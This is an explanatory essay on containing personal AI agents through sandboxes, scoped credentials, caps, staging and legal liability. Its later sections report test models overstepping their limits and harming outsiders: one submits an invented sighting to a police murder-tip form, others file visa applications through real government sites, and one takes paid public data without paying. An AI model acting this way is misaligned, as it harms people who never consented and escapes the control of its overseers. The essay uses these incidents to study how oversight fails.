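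Microsoft's support page, *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), still described this arrangement in late June 2026. According to the page, an agent's account can also open any folder that every signed-in user can open, such as public user profiles. One of the page's principles is that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". A single choice for six folders is not very granular, and "Allow always" has no end date.

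Windows can now enforce much narrower limits through Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which became generally available on 7 October 2026, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. Developers list the files and networks an agent may use, and Windows enforces the list. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* gives the example of an agent that can edit a website's files but can't open the owner's personal documents.

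However, an owner can't turn MXC on in Settings. She depends on the agent's developer to build it in and write sensible rules. Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw support it, and Claude Code is due to follow. It's also uncertain how well MXC contains an agent. In August, before general availability, a reference note called *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* quoted the project's warning that MXC profiles shouldn't yet count as security boundaries and that the default policies were "overly permissive". Microsoft may have fixed these problems since.

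Copilot is getting three separate switches for reading files and recent activity, acting in Windows, and using models on the device, according to Infobae's *Microsoft habilitó que Copilot busque, ordene y envíe archivos propios* (2026). An owner will be able to let Copilot read without letting it act, but none of the switches lets the owner choose a folder. At a conference in November, Microsoft demonstrated Copilot moving files but gave no release date, according to Head Topics' *Microsoft Copilot Windows 11*.

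### Credentials for one task, and for one night

What the agent can do on an outside service depends on its credentials. If it needs to read one calendar, a read-only token for that calendar prevents it from deleting appointments or opening the owner's email, whatever goes wrong on her computer.

The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes several ways to issue such tokens. Some systems choose the permissions by comparing their meaning with the task, which may involve a model that can choose badly. Others use tokens that an agent can narrow for its helpers but never widen. A third approach never shows the agent the password, so the agent can't leak it. The owner approves an exact description of an operation, and a separate program, the custodian, holds the password and carries out only that operation.

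A custodian is a tempting target for attackers, and somebody has to build one for each service. The common standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other offer only coarse permissions, so a token limited to exactly the right task may not exist. An agent can also do harm within the limits of a narrow token. For example, an agent allowed to read one calendar can copy a medical appointment from it into a message, if it has some other way to send messages.

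Permissions can also expire unless the owner renews them, which limits the harm from work she has forgotten or never knew about. The cloud job in the earlier example sent a wrong invoice every five minutes, and sent 72 on average before its owner stopped it. If its email credential expires at 02:00, a job that starts at a random moment between 22:00 and 02:00 sends 24 wrong invoices on average and 48 at most, even if the owner never reads the log.

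Expiry can also interrupt good work. An agent that loses access while reorganising a folder may leave files split between the old and new locations. If the owner renews every permission out of habit, expiry no longer limits the agent. Queued requests can still go through after the expiry date, as they can after a revocation. Even the shortest practical expiry time gives an agent long enough to send a harmful email.

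### Caps on how much can go wrong

A cap limits the number of deletions or messages, or the amount of money, before the agent has to stop. It doesn't require anyone to recognise an action as wrong. If K is the cap, the expected number of harmful actions N is limited by

N ≤ min(K, h(d + r))

where h(d + r) is the earlier estimate for an agent without a cap. With a cap of ten emails a night, the invoice job sends at most ten. That is fewer than the 14 it sends when the owner gets an alert after ten minutes.

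The cap has to count effects, such as deleted files, rather than tool calls. `rm -r photos` is one tool call but may delete 10,000 files, so a limit of 200 tool calls would be almost useless. A limit of 200 deleted files, enforced by the filesystem, would work. A single cap also has to cover the agent and everything that acts for it, because five helpers with 200 deletions each can together delete 1,000 files.

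Simultaneous requests can also break a limit. Suppose an agent has spent €90 of a €100 budget and requests two purchases of €10 at once. If the software checks both before recording either, it approves both and the agent spends a total of €110. One system in the survey tracks a session's budget and history to reject forbidden combinations of actions, but its guarantee assumes that it decides on requests one at a time.

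A cap set too low stops legitimate work, and one set too high allows more harm. A cap also counts every item equally, so an agent that stays well below 200 deletions may still delete the only copy of a thesis.

### Checking again at the last moment

An owner might approve an email at 22:00 for the agent to send at 07:00. Overnight, the recipient's address might change, or the owner might withdraw her approval. A check just before sending would compare the message, recipient and permission with what she approved, and cancel the email if any of them no longer matched.

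The same method can protect files. Before deleting an original, software can confirm that the backup opens and that its contents match. It should also confirm that it is deleting the file it just checked, because another program could have put a different file under the same name. One system in the survey does this by identifying the actual object before it decides and checking again at the moment of use.

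These checks work only for conditions that someone has thought of in advance. Software can confirm that a backup is identical, but not that the owner wanted to delete the original. Somebody also has to mark the irreversible steps, which is hard when a routine command can include one unnoticed. The checks also add a delay, and if the service that confirms permissions is down, the agent should stop, even though the action might be harmless.

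### Holding changes until the owner accepts them

With staging, the agent works on what looks like the real disk, but its changes go into a holding area. The owner later accepts or discards them. Her files stay as they were until she accepts the changes, so she can sleep for ten hours and still discard harmful ones.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that works this way. It lists the files the agent created, changed, deleted or renamed, and the agent can't accept its own changes. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command did to the files, so the agent can undo a mistake by returning to an earlier snapshot. Version control such as git offers something similar for code, but it misses files outside the project and any it is configured to ignore. It also keeps its history in a folder that the agent can delete.

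Nobody can undo a program's reading of a secret, so YoloFS puts permission rules on file paths. It can prompt the owner before a program opens her private key, whatever command started the program. If she doesn't answer in time, YoloFS blocks access to the key.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command also destroyed or overwrote files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and stopped to ask in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight and accepted the changes in three. In one of those three, it noticed that a deployment script had deleted the source folder but took this for normal behaviour.

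The original files survived in all 11 projects because nobody had accepted the changes. The researchers didn't test whether owners would have rejected the three sets of changes that the agent considered normal. An owner can understand "deleted: src/" much more easily than `make clean`, but could overlook it in a long list. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was probably easier to notice than in a large project.

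Staging also delays the benefits of the work, because other programs use the old files until the owner accepts the new ones. And it works only for actions that can be held for approval. In Microsoft's Copilot demonstration, for example, the agent drafted an email to an accountant and stopped before sending it. But a filesystem can't take back a purchase or a message that has already left the computer.

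### The same clean-up on two nights

Suppose an owner asks an agent at 22:00 to free disk space by deleting videos that she has already backed up to a cloud service. At 23:00 the agent starts treating any two videos with the same name as copies. Her camera reuses names, so the agent is deleting videos that exist nowhere else, at ten a minute, and emptying the recycle bin as it goes. It has also scheduled a clean-up of her Documents folder for 03:00, and she won't wake until 08:00.

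On the first night, the agent has full access to her account. By 08:00 it has permanently deleted 5,400 videos, and the scheduled job has gone through her documents.

On the second night, the agent has its own account, which can open only the Videos folder. It can delete at most 200 files, its permission expires at 02:00, and the filesystem stages every change. The agent makes the same mistake and reaches the deletion limit at 23:20. The 03:00 job fails because the permission has expired, and the account couldn't have opened Documents anyway.

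| Possible harm | Full access | With the four limits |
|---|---|---|
| Unique videos deleted by 08:00 | 5,400 | None, but 200 await her decision |
| Documents deleted at 03:00 | Yes | No |
| Private video uploaded to a website | Possible | Still possible |
| Backups deleted from the cloud service | Possible | Still possible |
| Email sent from her account | Possible | Possible only if she gave the agent access to it |

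The cap matters even though staging protects the files. At 15 seconds each, she can review 200 proposed deletions in 50 minutes. Without the cap, the agent would have proposed 1,800 by 02:00, and reviewing them would take seven and a half hours, so she would probably accept most of them unread. With the cap, she would lose at most 200 videos if she accepted everything.

The limits also leave the disk as full in the morning as it was the night before, because a staged deletion frees no space until she accepts it. A check just before deletion that compared the contents of each video with its backup would have prevented the mistake itself, and the agent could then have safely deleted the matching videos overnight.

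The remaining harms involve other people's computers. To see which videos are in the cloud, the agent needs a credential for the cloud service. If that credential also allows deletion, the agent can delete the backups, and neither the staging area nor the cap on her own disk applies to them. A read-only credential would prevent this.

Disclosure is harder to limit. If the agent can reach the open internet, it can upload a video to a website, perhaps just to find out what format it is in. Neither staging nor a cap on deletions prevents the upload. The owner can block every address except the ones the agent needs, but if the agent's model runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor still receives the file names and anything else the agent passes to the model. A private video is fully protected only if the agent can't access it.

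### Won't owners just switch the limits off?

If strict limits make an agent useless, its owner may remove them and end up with less protection than looser limits would have given. Zhong and colleagues report that repeated offers to leave the sandbox push people to disable it. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, describes customers who feel they have only two choices, one of which is to give agents unrestricted access and hope for the best. Many Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off, which suggests that many people choose unrestricted access.

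Better-designed limits may interrupt people less. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, while the average number of interruptions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4. Codex, with its sandbox, also averaged 0.4. This is good evidence that limiting an agent's effects needn't hinder simple work. But each task was a single operation, such as copying a file, and the test software approved every request. With nobody there to approve requests at night, a task that needed a file outside the project would fail or wait until morning.

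Developers can also find out what an agent needs before they enforce a limit. MXC has a permissive mode that allows and records actions the rules would have blocked, and a learning mode that blocks them and records the attempts. This should reduce false stops. However, the record may include actions the agent didn't need to take. If it read the owner's tax return during the trial without needing to, a developer who turns the record straight into rules will let it do so again.

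An owner could also make the exceptions temporary. The Cursor user needed deletion for one clean-up, so the project might have been saved if protection had come back on automatically an hour later. A time limit wouldn't help someone who wants the protection off permanently. A company can refuse to let employees turn it off, and Microsoft plans to let administrators impose their own MXC restrictions, but nobody can overrule an owner on her home computer.

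The objection is strongest against a sandbox that blocks ordinary work, because the owner has to deal with it every day. It is weaker against a generous cap or a separate account with the right folders, which she may rarely notice. Staging falls in between because it lets the agent work freely but gives her changes to review every morning. None of these tests followed owners for months, so they don't show whether people would keep reviewing the changes or start accepting everything, as many already do with prompts.

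## Whose permission and whose responsibility does the owner's consent leave out?

An owner has the final say on her home computer, but an agent working there can affect people who never gave their consent. Suppose she asks the agent to organise a friend's birthday dinner. It reads old messages from the guests to find out what they can't eat, signs in to a shop to order a cake, and emails the invitations. It also reserves tables at three restaurants and fails to cancel the two it doesn't need.

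The owner can accept risks to her own files and money, but she can't give her guests' permission for software to read what they wrote to her, or waive the shop's rules about who may use its website. The people who receive the invitations have to decide whether to trust them, and two restaurants each hold a table for a party that never arrives.

### Other people's data

An owner can usually open every message and photo on her computer, but much of what they contain is about other people. When an agent reads them, it normally sends their contents to the company that runs the model. A friend who chose to tell the owner about a medical condition had no chance to object to the company seeing it.

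The law doesn't always require consent from the other people whose data an agent handles. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so someone sorting her own messages usually doesn't need permission from everyone who wrote them, although the companies that process the messages for her still have duties. The exemption doesn't cover businesses, which need a legal ground for using personal data, such as consent or a contract with the customer. If a business relies on consent, the customer's agreement covers only the purpose she agreed to, and an employee can't widen that purpose by clicking "allow".

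ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* describes an agent that a company has authorised to read customer records in one system and write to a marketing platform. When the agent copies a customer's data from one to the other, it uses the data in a way she never explicitly agreed to. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, permitted steps also produced a forbidden result, but the owner would have objected if she had noticed. In ITPro's example the owner may be happy with the result, so making her more attentive wouldn't protect the customer.

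Maurice Sikkink of the software company Stormly told ITPro that asking again at every step would make agents "almost pointless". He prefers to keep the agent inside a clearly defined boundary. That works for the customer only if the boundary reflects what she agreed to as well as what the company finds useful.

### A shopping agent that Amazon didn't want

Online services can object to an agent that a customer has allowed to use their account, and Amazon has done so in court. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop in a customer's own Amazon account. Judge Smith (2026) explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that Comet runs on the customer's computer. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's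 directly.

Amazon says it told Perplexity at least five times between November 2024 and October 2025 that Perplexity's agents couldn't covertly use the store, according to Press Gazette's *US publishers back Amazon in AI agent access dispute with Perplexity*. It also accuses Perplexity of making the assistant in its Comet browser look like an ordinary Chrome browser, so that Amazon couldn't tell it from a human customer. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

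In March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon, finding strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, on this view, an agent's access may be unlawful even though the account holder agreed to it. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the appeals court paused the ban within days.

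On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the ban. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* calls this the first federal appeals court decision on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The judges concluded that the customer was the one who "accessed" Amazon, using the assistant as her tool. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" gains access, meaning a person or an organisation, and on the evidence so far Perplexity hadn't entered Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

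This is a narrow win for owners. The court decided who had entered Amazon's computers, but not whether a customer's permission outweighs Amazon's refusal. It left Amazon free to restrict agents through its terms of service, and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws for the assistant's actions. The reasoning may also apply poorly to a browser the vendor hosts, because the vendor's own machines then contact the website.

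Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, Konnath (2026) reported in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court rejected Amazon's latest bid on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted.

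At a hearing on the amended lawsuit on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had dismissed parts of the lawsuit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet made a final decision on whether Perplexity broke the law. The March and August decisions concerned a temporary ban, and the December one decided only which claims could continue.

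Amazon now relies more on contracts. In September it also began blocking Muse, Meta's personal assistant, and showed Muse's users a notice that unauthorised agents violate its Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". An owner who sends an agent into her account may therefore be breaking her contract with Amazon, even if the anti-hacking law allows it.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. News publishers support Amazon partly because advertisers pay to reach people, and a publisher that can't tell agents from subscribers can't measure its audience. Two civil-liberties groups, the Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union, had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation of the anti-hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates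 Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

Amazon has an obvious commercial interest here, since it sells its own agents and, as Perplexity points out, an agent doesn't look at adverts. Its security evidence at the appeal was thin, because only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that site wasn't Amazon. Still, a shop has a good case for knowing when it is dealing with software, even if customers also have a good case for choosing how they shop. An agent that identified itself would give the shop that information, but would also be easier to block.

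### Banks that won't take the customer's word

Several large US banks announced restrictions on outside agents in October 2026. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup block agents that sign in with a customer's password. JPMorgan and Citigroup still let customers share information such as balances through approved read-only connections. Schwab is building connections that let outside agents see balances but not move money, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

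The news site Axios reported that major banks were blocking agents, and Reuters confirmed this on 22 October with two people familiar with the situation. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* relays both reports. Axios said some agents had apparently gone beyond their instructions and some had contacted customer service centres. The reports don't confirm that any customer lost money, and Morgan Stanley, which also blocks agents, said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. A banking source cautioned Reuters that access isn't automatically unauthorised if the customer chose to share her password.

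Banks have a real security problem, because they can't tell an agent using the customer's password from the customer. But they also profit when customers neglect their money. Checking accounts pay roughly 0.1% interest on average, while some alternatives pay 3.3% or more. On $10,000, that is $10 a year compared with at least $330. An agent could move the money automatically, which by one estimate could cost banks $47 billion a year. Banks would therefore have a reason to keep out even a perfectly safe agent.

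Wells Fargo doesn't block agents outright, but under its terms from 24 November, customers use them at their own risk, every transaction an agent starts counts as authorised by the customer, and the bank has no duty to monitor the agent. Chase's new agreement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly makes customers responsible for everything done by an agent they give access to. Chase also forbids agents to sign in with a customer's password, so a customer who consents to an agent's access can be responsible for what it does even though her consent wasn't enough to permit it to sign in.

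IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that Bank of America is working on rules for who would be liable for payments that agents authorise. The bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to authorise any money leaving an account. A customer who approves a single payment directly with the bank, after seeing the amount and recipient, gives much more specific consent than one who hands over a password.

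### Strangers who receive what an agent sends

Amazon and the banks can at least block an agent they don't want, but an outsider who doesn't know an agent is involved can't. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had interacted with real websites during tests in ways it hadn't intended, and many of the sites belonged to government agencies.

Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that, in one test, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to perform example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. It invented a sighting of someone "matching the description" near the scene, asked the police to get in touch, and submitted the form.

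The Indian Express' *Anthropic discloses rogue AI incident involving fake homicide tip to police* reports that Anthropic had told the model not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but hadn't barred it from submitting forms. A false tip deletes nothing, so a model could easily fail to recognise it as destructive. Anthropic believes, perhaps rightly, that Claude was producing example content for the task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but a detective reading the tip couldn't have known that.

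The police department's spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it. The victim's family and anyone who matched the invented sighting had the most to lose from a false lead, and none of them had any part in the test. Anthropic was both developer and owner, but its consent to the test couldn't cover them.

The police say Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told them on 7 October, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), a partisan opinion article that also draws on a State Department statement. Detection therefore took 72 days, and Anthropic took another nine to tell the police. As with OpenAI's Medicare breach, the outsider depended on the operator to check its own records and report what it found.

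A State Department official also confirmed that an Anthropic test model had submitted 19 visa applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026. The department processed none of them. In a similar case, a model couldn't use a practice version of a government form, so it found the real website and submitted the form there. Anthropic didn't say which agency was involved. Other models took public data that normally costs money. Mythos 5, for example, requested an access token from a state agency's website and used it to get data without paying the fee.

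These cases show that harm can fall entirely on someone who gave no permission and receives no log. They come from tests, and Anthropic searched for them, so they don't show how often owners' agents bother strangers. Anthropic has since moved some tests offline and restricted what its models can do with web tools, which protects outsiders without relying on a spam filter.

Criminal law may not fill the gap either. Pennsylvania makes it an offence for "a person" to pretend to give police information about a crime when he knows he has none. The model isn't a person, and nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it.

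### What agency law adds

Long before software could place an order, courts had to decide when one person's actions bind someone who is absent. The American Law Institute summarised the US rules in its Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), which isn't a statute but which courts often follow. Under it, agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other agrees to do so.

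An AI agent isn't a legal agent in this ordinary sense. It isn't a person, so it can't hold rights, owe the principal a duty of loyalty or pay damages. A comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction unexpectedly. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of Comet's assistant, though it was interpreting a different law.

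The rules for human agents are still a useful guide, because courts may borrow from them and because they distinguish two kinds of authority that the word "permission" does not. An agent has *actual authority* if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that she wants it to act that way. It has *apparent authority* if an outsider reasonably believes that it may act for the principal, and that belief can be traced to something the principal did.

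Suppose a human assistant at a small print shop has ordered paper from the same supplier through the shop's email for six months, and the owner has paid every invoice. On Monday the owner tells the assistant to stop ordering, but on Tuesday the assistant orders another $400 of paper. The assistant no longer has actual authority, but the owner will probably still have to pay, because the supplier didn't know about Monday's conversation and she had given it good reason to trust orders from that address.

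Under the Restatement, ending actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still acts for the principal. Similarly, if an owner told her assistant never to spend more than $100 but didn't tell the supplier, the limit may not protect her. The rule puts the loss on the principal, who could have prevented it by telling the outsider.

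If an AI agent placed Tuesday's order, a court could apply the same reasoning by analogy, or treat the email as the owner's own because her tool sent it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows automated programs to form contracts even if no person reviewed the terms. So an owner who revokes an agent's access should also tell the people it has been dealing with.

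The analogy between AI agents and human agents is weakest for actual authority, which depends on what the agent reasonably believed. A court can ask a human assistant why she thought she could order more paper, but a model's explanation is much less reliable evidence.

Principals usually control human agents by rewarding good work, monitoring what they do and enforcing rules. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt doubts that these methods will work well for AI agents that make decisions people can't interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale. An owner may see which supplier the agent chose but be unable to tell whether it chose well, and it may have placed fifty more orders by the time she asks.

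Kolt's doubts apply mainly to monitoring that requires someone to understand and judge the agent's decisions. A spending cap still works when nobody knows why the agent tried to spend the money. But a cap protects the owner's budget and does little for a stranger the agent falsely accuses. Kolt therefore argues for new technical and legal arrangements, based on inclusivity, visibility and liability, that do more than keep an agent obedient to its user.

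### Who should bear the loss?

Suppose an agent misreads an invoice and sends $2,000 of the print shop's money to a fraudster, who disappears. The owner is the obvious candidate to bear the loss. She chose the agent, decided what it could reach and would have benefited if it had worked. An outsider can usually find her, but may not know which model she uses. If she never had to pay for her agent's mistakes, she would have less reason to limit what it can do.

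The owner may have had little chance of preventing the agent's error. She can't inspect the model, and the vendor may have chosen the default settings and changed them in an update. The developer, however, can fix an error for every customer at once. If thousands of owners each lose $2,000 to the same misreading and have to bear the loss themselves, the developer has only a weak incentive to correct the fault.

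Developers can reply that they don't know what is on each owner's computer and didn't tell this owner to give the agent her banking password. If they had to pay for every bad instruction, they might restrict their products severely or stop offering them. That is a good argument against blanket liability, but a poor one when the product itself is defective. A new EU directive treats software as a product and lets individuals claim for certain harms without proving negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The harms include the destruction of data that isn't used for professional purposes, but not a purely financial loss like this one.

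Sometimes another company deploys the agent. If an accounting firm had offered the agent to the print shop as part of its service, the firm would have chosen it, set its permissions and charged a fee, so it would be hard for the firm to blame the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But a deployer may know no more about the model's hidden faults than the owner does, which is a reason to let it recover part of any compensation it pays from the developer.

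The bank's responsibility is the hardest to decide. The bank never agreed to deal with the agent and couldn't tell it apart from the customer. Making the bank pay would also give it another reason to block agents. But the bank designs the payment system, and can delay an unusual transfer or ask the customer to confirm the recipient. Its argument against paying is much weaker if it has offered a connection for agents, or if the customer had already told it that the agent was no longer allowed to make payments.

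US payment rules already depend on that kind of notice. Regulation E, which protects consumers when money moves electronically, limits what a customer loses through an unauthorised transfer. But if she gave someone her card or password, that person's transfers generally don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. An owner who shares the password to a personal account with an agent and later changes her mind should therefore tell the bank as well as stop the agent. The rule refers to a "person", however, and its application to software is unsettled. It also doesn't cover business accounts such as the print shop's. The National Law Review advises banks to prepare for such notices by recording which agent the customer means and being able to replace her credentials on request.

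No single party should bear every loss. It makes sense for the owner to pay when she gave an agent her full account and a careless instruction, for the developer to pay when the product was defective, and for the bank to pay when it ignored a notice. Someone who had no dealings with any of them has the best claim not to pay. He may still bear the loss, because to recover it he has to discover that an agent caused it, find out whose agent it was and prove that someone was at fault.

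Contracts can shift losses among the people who sign them, as the banks' new terms do, but they can't make people who didn't sign, such as the Philadelphia police or a guest whose medical details leaked, accept a loss.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses outsiders more directly, but only for high-risk AI systems. Human oversight of these systems must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That includes the rights of people who never chose to use the system, such as job applicants an employer uses it to rank.

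The provider, usually the developer, has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
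- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another provision, Article 26, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

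Article 14 requires more than a permission prompt and a log. A person who can't understand the action she is approving, or whose stop button leaves queued work running, doesn't have the oversight the article describes. But the article doesn't require a human to approve every action, and no design can ensure that the overseer pays attention.

Most agents that tidy folders or book tables aren't high-risk. The high-risk category covers listed uses in areas such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and policing, as well as AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Classification depends more on how a system is used than on what the product is called, so a company that sets a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants can make it a high-risk system, and can take on the provider's duties by doing so.

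These duties don't apply yet. Article 14 was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Even then, Article 14 normally won't cover an owner whose agent deletes old videos at home.
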